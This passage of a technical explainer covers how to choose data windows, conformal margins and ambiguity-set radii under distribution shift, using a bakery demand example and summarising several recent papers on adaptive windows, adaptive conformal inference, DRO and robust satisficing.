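The statistical error is the gap between the records and the average of the w distributions that produced them. The drift error is the gap between that average and today's distribution. The same triangle inequality applies as before, with the average over the window as the source and today's distribution as the deployment environment.

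Statistical error falls as 1/√w. If the distribution moves by at most a fixed amount per record, the bound on drift error grows in proportion to w. For example, the total error might be at most 0.5/√w + 0.001w.

| Records in the window | Statistical part | Drift part | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.168 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

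Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 250^(2/3), so the best window is about 40 records. The bound is about 0.12 for that window and about 0.43 for 400 records. A margin based on sample size alone would be 0.025 for 400 records, a seventeenth of the bound.

A bound of the form a/√w + bw has a minimum of about 1.89 · a^(2/3) · b^(1/3), so the drift b has to be eight times slower to halve the minimum. A longer log does not lower it, because the best window leaves out the extra years. Collecting records more often does lower it. If the bakery collected twice as many independent records per day, the drift per record would halve and the minimum would fall by about 21%.

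The same cube root appears in a 1998 result by Long, which Mazzetto and Upfal cite. If successive distributions differ by at most Δ in total variation, one can learn a classifier with error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures how rich the family of classifiers is. No method can improve on this order for every sequence that meets the assumption.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

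The best window depends on the drift rate, which the analyst rarely knows. If each time step provides many records, the analyst can estimate the distances between the distributions of different periods and give less weight to the periods that differ most from the present. With one record per step, this is often impossible because a single record provides very little information about its distribution.

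Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating the drift:

1. Start with a window of r = 1 record.
2. Compare the last r records with the last 2r. The measure is the largest difference between the two averages over all functions of interest, such as the losses of every candidate decision.
3. If the difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the statistical error with r records, double the window and repeat.
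4. If the difference is larger, or the log is too short to double the window again, stop and use the last r records.

Doubling the window reduces the statistical error. It also increases the drift error, but by no more than the distance between the average distributions of the two windows, which we can estimate from the data. If the estimated distance is small, doubling does not worsen the error bound. If it exceeds 4S(r), some distribution in the last 2r steps differs from today's by more than S(r), so a larger window could have a substantial drift error.

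With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error is at most a constant factor times the best bound any window could give, even one chosen with knowledge of the drift, plus a very small logarithmic term. Without drift, the algorithm keeps extending the window, and the error goes to zero as more data are logged.

The adaptive method can also use a long window when changes cancel out. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the distribution moves back and forth by Δ at every step, so past distributions are never further than Δ from today's. A method designed for steady drift discards most of the log, and its error bound is of order Δ^(1/3). With a long enough log, the adaptive method's bound is of order Δ. If Δ = 0.001, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

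The algorithm can miss a large recent change, though. Suppose the bakery tracks only its share of busy days, and S(r) is 0.5/√r. The last 2r days are the newest r and the r before them, so the algorithm stops only if the shares in these two halves differ by more than 4/√r. To detect a jump from 70% to 90%, it needs more than 400 days on each side of the change.

If the jump happened 100 days ago and the log covers 1,024 days, the algorithm will almost certainly use the whole log. It then estimates the share at about 72%, although the current share is 90%. Using only the last 100 days would typically give an error of 3 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem, whose constant factor is large (the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21). A lower threshold would detect the jump sooner, but noise would cause the algorithm to discard useful records more often, and the theorem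 would no longer apply.

For discrete outcomes, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the statistical error from the data instead of using a worst-case formula, which can give a tighter bound.

Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the latest record. It does not account for later changes, so a decision for next month needs a separate allowance for them.

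### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach is to correct the margin after each outcome. Since drifting data are not exchangeable, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the nominal error rate of split conformal prediction change over time. If the target error rate is α, the interval for day t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of the past scores. After the outcome is known, the rule is

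α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. Each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so 19 successes balance one miss.

Adding up the updates over T days gives

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / γ.

When α_t is zero or less, the interval is unlimited and cannot miss, so α_t cannot fall below −0.0095. If α_t starts at 0.05, there can be at most 0.05T + 5.95 misses in T days, however the data change. Over 1,000 days, the limit is 55 misses.

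This limit allows all the extra misses to occur in a row. Suppose a supermarket opens across the road and the forecast errors become larger than any in the log. Starting from α_t = 0.05, the bakery's intervals miss six days in a row before α_t falls below zero. For about two weeks after that, the intervals are infinitely wide, which brings average coverage back towards 95% but does not help the owner decide how many loaves to bake. The rule adjusts only after misses have happened, so it cannot improve the first decisions after a sudden change.

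A calm period beforehand can make this worse. If the scores come from an older, more variable period, the intervals will cover more than 95% of outcomes during the calm period and α_t will rise. If α_t has reached 0.20 when the supermarket opens, there will be 22 misses in a row instead of six.

A larger step size makes the rule react faster but also makes it less stable. At γ = 0.05, one ordinary miss lowers α_t from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the next interval unlimited if there are fewer than 399 past scores. With 399 or more, two misses are enough.

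### Adaptive radii

The radius of an ambiguity set can adapt in a similar way. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses one model to predict the distribution at the centre of the set and another to predict how far the true distribution lies from it. A conformal step then corrects the predicted radius using other tasks where this distance is known. Guo points out that an ordinary application with a single environment does not provide such distances, so they have to come from simulations, repeated environments or an observable substitute.

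In one experiment, Guo compared a fixed split conformal rule, an adaptive controller, and a rule that gives older data exponentially less weight. The data were a sequence of 1,500 observations with abrupt and gradual changes, and the coverage target was 95%.

| Rule | Coverage | Recovery after the abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller | 94.9% | 123 observations |
| Exponential weighting | 94.7% | 292 observations |
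| Fixed split | 59.3% | none recorded |

Both adaptive rules enlarged the radius after the abrupt change and reduced it again as conditions settled. They had almost the same number of misses, 77 and 80, but the second rule took more than twice as long to recover. Average coverage is therefore a poor measure of how well a rule handles an abrupt change. The recovery times come from a single sequence, so they may differ considerably in another.

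Guo separately tested whether information about the current context makes the ambiguity set more reliable. One method used a neural network to predict the distribution from the context, while the other ignored the context and centred the ball on the plain sample. Both used conformal calibration with a target of 95%, and Guo ran them on 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions. The table shows how often the ball contained the target distribution.

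| Condition | Centre predicted from context | Centre on the plain sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts within the training range | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Unseen low values | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Unseen high values | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Deliberately wrong predictive model | 19.4% | 68.9% |
| All conditions | 70.3% | 88.8% |

The context-based method had the smaller radius, but its ball contained the target less often and its decisions were slightly worse on average. It came close to the target only in contexts like those it had been trained on. With an extra safety margin, its ball contained the target 81.4% of the time overall, still less often than the simpler method's. A small learned radius may mean that the model predicts well, or that it underestimates its error in an unfamiliar context.

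These percentages are based on an approximation of the Wasserstein distance. In ten cases from a related experiment where Guo could compare it with an exact calculation, the average error was about 25%. The individual rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two methods is large.

A learned radius can also be too small because its training rewards small radii. In Guo's *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a network sets the radius each day for a portfolio of 20 American shares. Its training balances coverage against the size of the radius and the quality of the decisions. Over the final 515 days of data, the radius covered the forecast error 75.5% of the time, below the calibration target of 90%. It was on average about a third smaller than a fixed radius chosen on earlier data, and returns were similar (26.3%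 a year against 27.5%). An investor may accept this trade, but the radius no longer supports a 90% certificate.

### How long a shift can go unnoticed

Adaptive rules need outcomes, which can be slow or expensive to obtain. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that act on a prediction only when it seems reliable enough. A certificate means that at least 90% of the predictions acted on are correct, but it applies only to the distribution that produced the certification data.

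To test what happens after a shift, researchers took a system that classifies users' requests and turned some of its confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Their monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Small shifts are hard to detect because doing so takes many labels. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one request in 20 receives a label, the system handles about 10,800 requests while collecting them. Repeated tests need stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If 80 tests split that rate equally, each needs about 1,370 labels, or 27,000 requests. Halving the change almost quadruples the labels needed.

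Detecting a shift does not always allow a system to resume normal service. After a 5% shift, Priye and colleagues recalibrated a system with new labels. It then answered only about half of the requests, and 91.3% of those answers were correct. After a 10% shift, it could not certify any answers, so it abstained on every request. Re-weighting old records to match new inputs would not have helped, because the inputs had not changed.

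Without enough new outcomes, a certificate must rely on a limit on the shift. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, consider software that flags documents unlike a reference collection of human writing. As in the earlier coverage bound for prediction sets, moving to another population of human writers can raise the limit on the software's false-alert rate by at most the total variation distance between the two populations. This holds even when the distance is unknown, but calculating the new limit requires a justified upper bound on the distance. Mandap and colleagues note that a small sample of new documents does not provide such a bound without further assumptions. Almost every document is unique, so two samples usually share no documents even if they come from the same population.

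Alternatively, one can measure the false-alert rate directly on new human documents. An audit that finds no false alerts needs at least 2,995 independent documents to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A school that collects 100 a week would need 30 weeks, and its pupils' writing may change in that time. Choosing how long to collect documents therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a window.

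### Backtesting across past periods

A backtest applies a method to past periods. At each date, the analyst chooses a decision and computes its certificate from earlier records only, then checks both against what happened next. Unlike random folds, this keeps later records out of the training data. The gap between the last record and the test period should match the intended use. If the bakery will keep a plan for a year, testing it only on the following week would miss most of the drift.

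Guo's study of learned centres and radii includes a backtest on market data from December 2007 to December 2025. Each month, the method chose a portfolio using the previous 756 trading days, and Guo evaluated it over the next month. The conformal correction had only 12 earlier periods to use, but a 95% bound needs at least 19, so the corrected radius was infinite. Guo reports the corrected versions as inactive rather than successful.

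Another version used a normal distribution as the centre and a finite radius with an added safety margin. By Guo's operational check, its certificate held in 91.7% of the 216 months for a portfolio of 49 industries and in 98.6% for one of ten funds. But during the financial crisis and the crash at the start of the Covid pandemic, the industry portfolio lost money at annual rates of about 60% and 62%. Its largest fall from a peak was 55.1%, almost the same as the 55.3% for an equally weighted portfolio. The rules required the portfolio to stay fully invested, so no choice of radius could have protected it from a general fall in prices. A backtest should therefore report losses in the worst periods as well as the average success rate.

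The backtest also provides less evidence about crises than its number of months suggests. Guo examined three periods of stress, each spanning consecutive months. Even if crises were exchangeable, the next one would have a 1 in 4 chance of being worse than all three.

A calm record provides even less information. Suppose the bakery's certificate held in all of the last 60 months. If months are independent and future months resemble past ones, the owner can be 95% confident that the monthly failure rate is below 4.9%. But a supermarket opening across the road would change the conditions for every later month, and the log contains no example of it. If the chance of an opening is 1 in 30 each year, a five-year log will contain none 84% of the time, so the owner cannot tell from such a log whether the chance is 1 in 30 or zero.

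The owner also can't tell from the log how many customers the bakery would lose. She could learn more about that from a few bakeries that have had a supermarket open nearby than from five more uneventful years of her own records.

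## Setting the radius when something is known about the shift

Suppose the owner learns that at similar bakeries, a new supermarket nearby reduced demand by about 10 loaves a day. This figure may be wrong, and she still has to decide how large a radius to base on it.

### A bound on loss in deployment

Most earlier guarantees do not help with this choice. As Li and colleagues point out, they measure either the loss in the source environment or the worst case over the ambiguity set. In such bounds a larger radius only weakens the guarantee, so there is never a reason to enlarge the ball. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss in one particular deployment environment, which is how much worse the decision does there than the best one available. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

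L · (distance from the ball to the deployment distribution) + Λ(r) + (J_source − J_deployment) + estimation error.

L and J mean the same as in their bound for plain averaging, and the ball in the first term is centred on the source distribution. If the shift has size D, the first term is L · (D − r) until r reaches D, and zero after that.

Λ(r), the penalty for robustness, is the most that the expected loss of the best decision for the source can rise within the ball. It is zero when r is zero and grows with r.

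The remaining terms do not depend on r. The difference between the J values is the gap between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments, and more data does not reduce this gap. Estimation error falls as 1/√n in any dimension, because the proof compares expected losses rather than whole distributions.

Suppose some baking plans lose up to 2 euros more for each loaf of shift, but the best plan for present demand loses at most 0.50 euros more. The table shows the terms that depend on the radius, for a true shift of 10 loaves.

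| Radius | Uncovered shift | Cost of robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20.00 | €0.00 | €20.00 |
| 5 | €10.00 | €2.50 | €12.50 |
| 10 | €0.00 | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| 20 | €0.00 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 40 | €0.00 | €20.00 | €20.00 |

Setting the radius equal to the shift minimizes the bound, because each extra unit of radius reduces the first term by L until the ball reaches the deployment distribution, and raises the robustness penalty by at most L. This choice of radius does not depend on the sample size.

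In the example, each loaf by which the radius falls short of the shift adds 1.50 euros to the bound, and each loaf by which it exceeds the shift adds 0.50 euros. Choosing the radius is therefore like deciding how much stock to order. If the owner is unsure of the shift and wants the lowest bound on average, she should choose the radius that she thinks the shift has a 75% chance of staying below.

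A better bound does not always lead to a better decision. In Li and colleagues' example with loss |1 − xz| and every source observation at z = 1, the worst-case expected loss over a ball of radius r is 1 − x(1 − r). For any r below 1, this is lowest at x = 1, which is also the choice without a ball. A radius of 0.2 covers a shift to z = 1.2 and gives a valid upper bound of 0.2 on the loss, but the loss after the shift is 0.2 with or without the ball.

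### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues credit to Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), replaces the radius with a target τ for the expected loss. It chooses the decision x that solves

minimise k ≥ 0, subject to E_P[loss(x, Z)] ≤ τ + k · W(P, sample) for every distribution P.

The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the sample. The target must be at least the lowest average loss on the sample. If it exceeds that minimum by ε, the bound on excess loss is

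k · D + ε + (J_source − J_deployment) + estimation error.

Fragility is never larger than L, and a larger ε can lower it. Satisficing therefore reduces the loss per unit of distance, while DRO reduces the distance that counts toward the loss.

In the |1 − xz| example, a tolerance of ε = 1/6 helps if z shifts upward but hurts if it shifts downward. It gives x = 5/6, which has zero loss at z = 1.2. At z = 0.8, the loss is 0.33, while x = 1 would have a loss of only 0.20, the minimum possible there.

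To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues choose the radius and τ from the same information. If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, they set the radius to that size and τ to the worst-case loss of the ordinary decision over the ball. Both methods then give up about the same amount of performance for robustness. DRO has the better bound because its ball covers the whole shift, while the satisficing bound still includes the term k · D.

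If the user knows the direction but has to guess the size, the radius is the distance to the guessed distribution, and τ is the ordinary decision's loss there. DRO now pays for protection in every direction, including those the user has ruled out. A sufficient condition for satisficing to have the better bound, apart from estimation error, is

guessed shift / true shift ≤ 1 − k/L.

If k is 60% of L, the guess must be no more than 40% of the true shift. When the guess is correct or too high, the theory does not determine which bound is lower. If the known direction is the worst one for the ordinary decision, DRO has the better bound unless the guess is much too low.

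### Two inventory experiments

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a stock-ordering problem with two products. Demand for each averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Total stock cannot exceed 105. They restricted the ambiguity set to normal distributions with the original covariance, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have left the orders unchanged, as it did for the bakery.

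In the first test, the researchers gave both methods the size of the shift and drew 500 random directions for each size. DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing. Its advantage over the ordinary decision grew with the shift, though not in every direction. Satisficing generally did worse than the ordinary decision, especially for large shifts.

In the second test, demand rose by 16 units in a known direction, and guesses of the increase ranged from a third of its actual size to four times that size. When most of the increase was in the second product, both methods helped if the guess was far too low, and satisficing sometimes did better than DRO. DRO did better than satisficing when the guess was too high, but very high guesses hurt DRO too. When most of the increase was in the first product, satisficing quickly became worse than the ordinary decision as the guess grew, and DRO also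 did worse at high guesses.

The stock limit helps explain this. The ordinary order is about 103 units, so extra protection for the second product has to come mostly from stock of the first. If the second product would otherwise have run out, moving a unit to it saves 5 and costs at most 3. If demand rises for the first product instead, the same move can cost 4, because it leaves the first product one unit short and one unit of the second unsold.

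Each method also reduces the known direction to a single number, r or τ. A user who knows the direction could instead optimise directly for the guessed distribution, or protect only against shifts in that direction. The experiment compared DRO and satisficing only with the ordinary decision, so it does not show whether either method makes the best use of that knowledge.

In the second problem, ten stores order stock before they know demand. Afterwards they can transfer goods or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand averages 20 units per store. The true increase in demand, as a vector across the stores, has length 4, or about 1.3 units per store if the stores share it equally.

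When the guess was far too low, both methods were generally cheaper than the ordinary plan, and satisficing was cheaper than DRO. The cost of guessing too high depended on the price of initial stock. At a price of 5, DRO soon ordered so much that transfers and emergency orders almost disappeared. Any further stock was wasted, and DRO's total cost was well above that of satisficing or the ordinary plan. At a price of 20, DRO increased its orders less sharply and could be cheaper than satisficing, whose orders rose steadily with the guess.

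Without transfers, an unneeded unit wastes 5 at the low price and a missing one costs an extra 25. At the high price, the figures are 20 and 10. The case for building up stock under a worst-case method is therefore much stronger when stock is cheap. Satisficing had a lower 95th-percentile cost in most settings, so a manager who worries mainly about very expensive days might prefer it even where DRO has the lower average cost.

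### Separate allowances for estimation error and shift

In Wasserstein distance, the allowances for estimation error and shift can be added. If a ball of radius r_n contains the source distribution with 95% probability, and the shift is at most D, then a ball of radius r_n + D with the same center contains the deployment distribution with at least 95% probability. For a bakery with one product, r_n might be 5 loaves after 100 days and 0.5 after 10,000. If D is 10 loaves, the total radius falls from 15 to 10.5 loaves, and more data can't bring it below 10.

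This is safe but cautious, because it assumes that both gaps point in the same direction. With many products, r_n is also very large. Li and colleagues' bound avoids the large r_n because its radius covers only the shift, and estimation error enters separately as a loss term of order 1/√n. But the bound is on excess loss and contains the unknown gap between the J values, so the owner cannot use it to certify what she will lose.

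Adding two KL allowances in this way can fail, as the log of busy days showed. The set with separate KL and total variation allowances that Chan and colleagues study avoids this problem by linking the gaps through an intermediate distribution. Bennouna and Van Parys proposed it in 2022. A distribution P belongs to the set if there is some Q with

KL(sample, Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ α,

where TV is total variation. Q represents the distribution that actually produced the records, and P the one that matters for the decision. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a precise large-sample sense, no smaller set contains the true distribution equally reliably for every corruption up to α. For a fixed r, the probability of missing it falls roughly as e^(−rn).

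In the stock-out example, where the second town's true rate was 15%, setting α to 0.05 and using the one-sided KL radius of 1.35/n gives a certificate of about 0.166 after 1,000 days and 0.1505 after a million. The allowance for estimation error shrinks from 0.016 to 0.0005, but the 0.05, which the user has to supply, does not change.

The total variation part can be expensive when rare outcomes are very costly. The worst case can move a share α of the probability to the worst possible outcome, so the worst-case expected loss is at least

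(1 − α) · average loss + α · largest possible loss.

If the average loss is 30 euros, the maximum is 1,000 euros and α is 0.05, the worst-case average loss is 78.50 euros. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case average is infinite. A Wasserstein allowance avoids this for losses that change gradually with the outcome, because it also limits how far outcomes can move.

### Corruption before the decision, change after it

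Total variation is symmetric, so the same α can describe errors in 5% of the log or a change affecting 5% of future days. Blanchet and colleagues argue that the two cases call for opposite responses. If the world changes after the decision, the decision maker has already committed and should prepare for the worst distribution in the set. If someone corrupted the data beforehand, the decision maker acts last and can try to undo the damage. Classical robust statistics can be seen as doing this by taking the most favourable distribution from a set of plausible clean versions of the data and choosing the best decision for it.

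Suppose the bakery lost 20 euros on each of 95 days and 200 euros, the most it can lose, on each of the other five. The average loss is 29 euros. With an α of 0.05, the worst case doubles the share of bad days and gives 38 euros, while the most favourable case removes them and gives 20. If the five records are typing errors, preparing for the worst case doubles the weight of the errors. If they are festival days and the town plans more festivals, removing them would be a serious mistake. The numbers alone fit both explanations, so the owner has to find out how the records came about.

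Chan and colleagues trace this conflict to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. If any distribution is possible, a record of 5,000 loaves may be genuine, but if the owner knows that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, a record that far from the others is almost certainly an error. Restricting the set to normal distributions removes the implausible explanations. For a class of distributions that includes this example, they prove that the restricted set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator for contaminated data.

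### A small sample from deployment

An analyst with a few records from the deployment environment can estimate part of the shift. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a method that keeps an existing forecasting model and uses new records to correct its probabilities.

Suppose the 80th percentile of demand is 120 loaves in the first town's model and 100 loaves in the second town. The method then maps 120 loaves to 100, and maps every other percentile in the first town's model to the same percentile in the second town. It applies this mapping to every distribution in the ambiguity set, which changes the set's shape as well as its centre.

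The radius that gives coverage of 1 − α is

(range of outcomes) · [ r_n + √(log(4/α) / 2m) ],

where α is now the failure probability, r_n bounds the error in the corrected probabilities and m is the number of simulated scenarios. For outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, an r_n of 0.05, 10,000 scenarios and 90% coverage, the radius is about 3 hours. It needs no term for the shift, provided that the new records come from the deployment distribution itself, because the shift has then become an estimation problem.

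One test used records of power outages in Indianapolis. The researchers fitted the original model to data from 2014 to 2016, then made monthly planning decisions from 2017 onward using only earlier data. They measured how much more each method cost than planning with perfect foresight. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around the old model became increasingly conservative. Refitting the model every month helped, but costs remained sensitive to changes over time. The corrected set had lower and more stable costs for most of the period, including during severe outages.

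This advantage may come partly from flexibility, since the correction could take almost any shape while the refitted model had to stay within its original family of distributions. In a simulation where only the mean of a normal distribution changed, refitting the normal model became competitive once the sample was large enough. Comparing the correction with a refitted flexible model would show how much the correction itself contributes.

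### Why some knowledge of the shift is necessary

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning from source data under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. For example, suppose the second town will buy either exactly 100 loaves every day or exactly 200, and the first town's log is the same in both cases. Whatever the bakery orders, it will be wrong by at least 50 loaves in one of them, which costs 100 euros a day at 2 euros per loaf. A longer log does not help, because it does not distinguish between the two cases. If the second possibility is 2,000 loaves instead of 200, the unavoidable loss is 1,900 euros a day.

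A limit on the shift makes a guarantee possible again. If demand is now always 150 loaves and can change by at most 10, ordering 150 loses at most 20 euros a day.

Sutter and colleagues use a different kind of partial knowledge, namely limits on certain averages in deployment. For example, a doctor may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45, although most patients in a study were older. The method selects, from the distributions that satisfy these limits, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the source. It then adds a KL ball of radius r to account for sampling error and chooses the decision with the best worst case.

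Suppose 20% of days are rainy in the first town and 60% in the second. Average demand is 80 loaves on rainy days and 110 on dry ones. The selected distribution raises the share of rainy days to 60% and leaves demand on each kind of day unchanged, so average demand falls from 104 loaves to 92. The radius r does not need to cover this change, because the method has already moved the centre of the ball.

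For the selected distribution, the probability that the chosen decision's expected loss exceeds its certificate is then at most about e^(−rn). If a supermarket has also changed how many loaves people buy on rainy days, the certificate may fail no matter how large n is.

In principle, the method can represent any shift that creates no new outcomes, as long as the user specifies the right averages. Choosing those averages for an arbitrary shift requires knowing the ratio of new to old probabilities, which is usually unknown. Policy-induced shift can be an exception, because an analyst who knows the old policy, the new policy and the transitions can calculate how often each action will occur in each situation, even without knowing the costs.

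### Sensitivity and the choice of radius

Blanchet and colleagues and the Michigan authors leave the choice of radius partly to the decision maker's attitude to risk. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, make this choice more systematic by estimating what each degree of caution costs. They use a penalty on divergence instead of a fixed radius, but the two forms produce the same family of decisions. For a KL penalty and a small robustness parameter δ, the worst-case objective is approximately

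average reward − (δ/2) · variance of the reward.

The variance measures how quickly the worst-case average falls as the distribution starts to move away from the data. Gotoh and colleagues show that in large samples, raising δ slightly above zero reduces the variance in proportion to δ but lowers the average reward only in proportion to δ². When δ is small, the loss in average reward is therefore small relative to the reduction in variance.

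One of their examples is an inventory problem in which each unit costs 2 and sells for 30. Demand comes from an exponential distribution with mean 10 in 70% of cases and mean 100 in the rest. Because this distribution is known, one can calculate the effect of ordering less than the best amount, about 150 units. The last column subtracts √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations, which approximates the worst case over a KL ball of radius 0.02.

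| Order | Average reward | Standard deviation | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 609 | 1,299 | 349 |
| 140 | 608 | 1,242 | 360 |
| 120 | 599 | 1,115 | 376 |
| 100 | 579 | 973 | 384 |

Reducing the order from 150 to 120 lowers the average reward by less than 2% and the standard deviation by 14%. Reducing it further to 100 lowers the average reward by another 20, about twice as much as the first reduction.

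The user does not know the distribution, so Gotoh and colleagues draw bootstrap samples from the log, compute the decision for each δ on each sample, and evaluate it on the original log. Averaging the results shows how the mean and variance of the reward change with δ, and the user picks a point on that curve. In their examples, setting δ from a standard confidence level such as 90% often gave very conservative decisions, because this method ignores the reward function. Choosing δ only to maximize average reward often gave too little protection.

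A user who always accepts the same trade between mean and variance will not reduce δ to zero as the log grows, because the variance of the reward does not disappear. The remaining δ reflects the user's preference rather than a measured shift. The bootstrap samples all come from one log, so they can show how much a given shift would hurt but not how large a shift to expect.

The size of the shift can change which order is best. Of the four orders in the table, 100 has the best worst case at a KL radius of 0.02, while 150 has the best at a radius of 0.0001. An owner who has seen demand change at similar shops can use those changes to choose between the two radii, and then decide whether the extra protection is worth giving up 30 in average reward.
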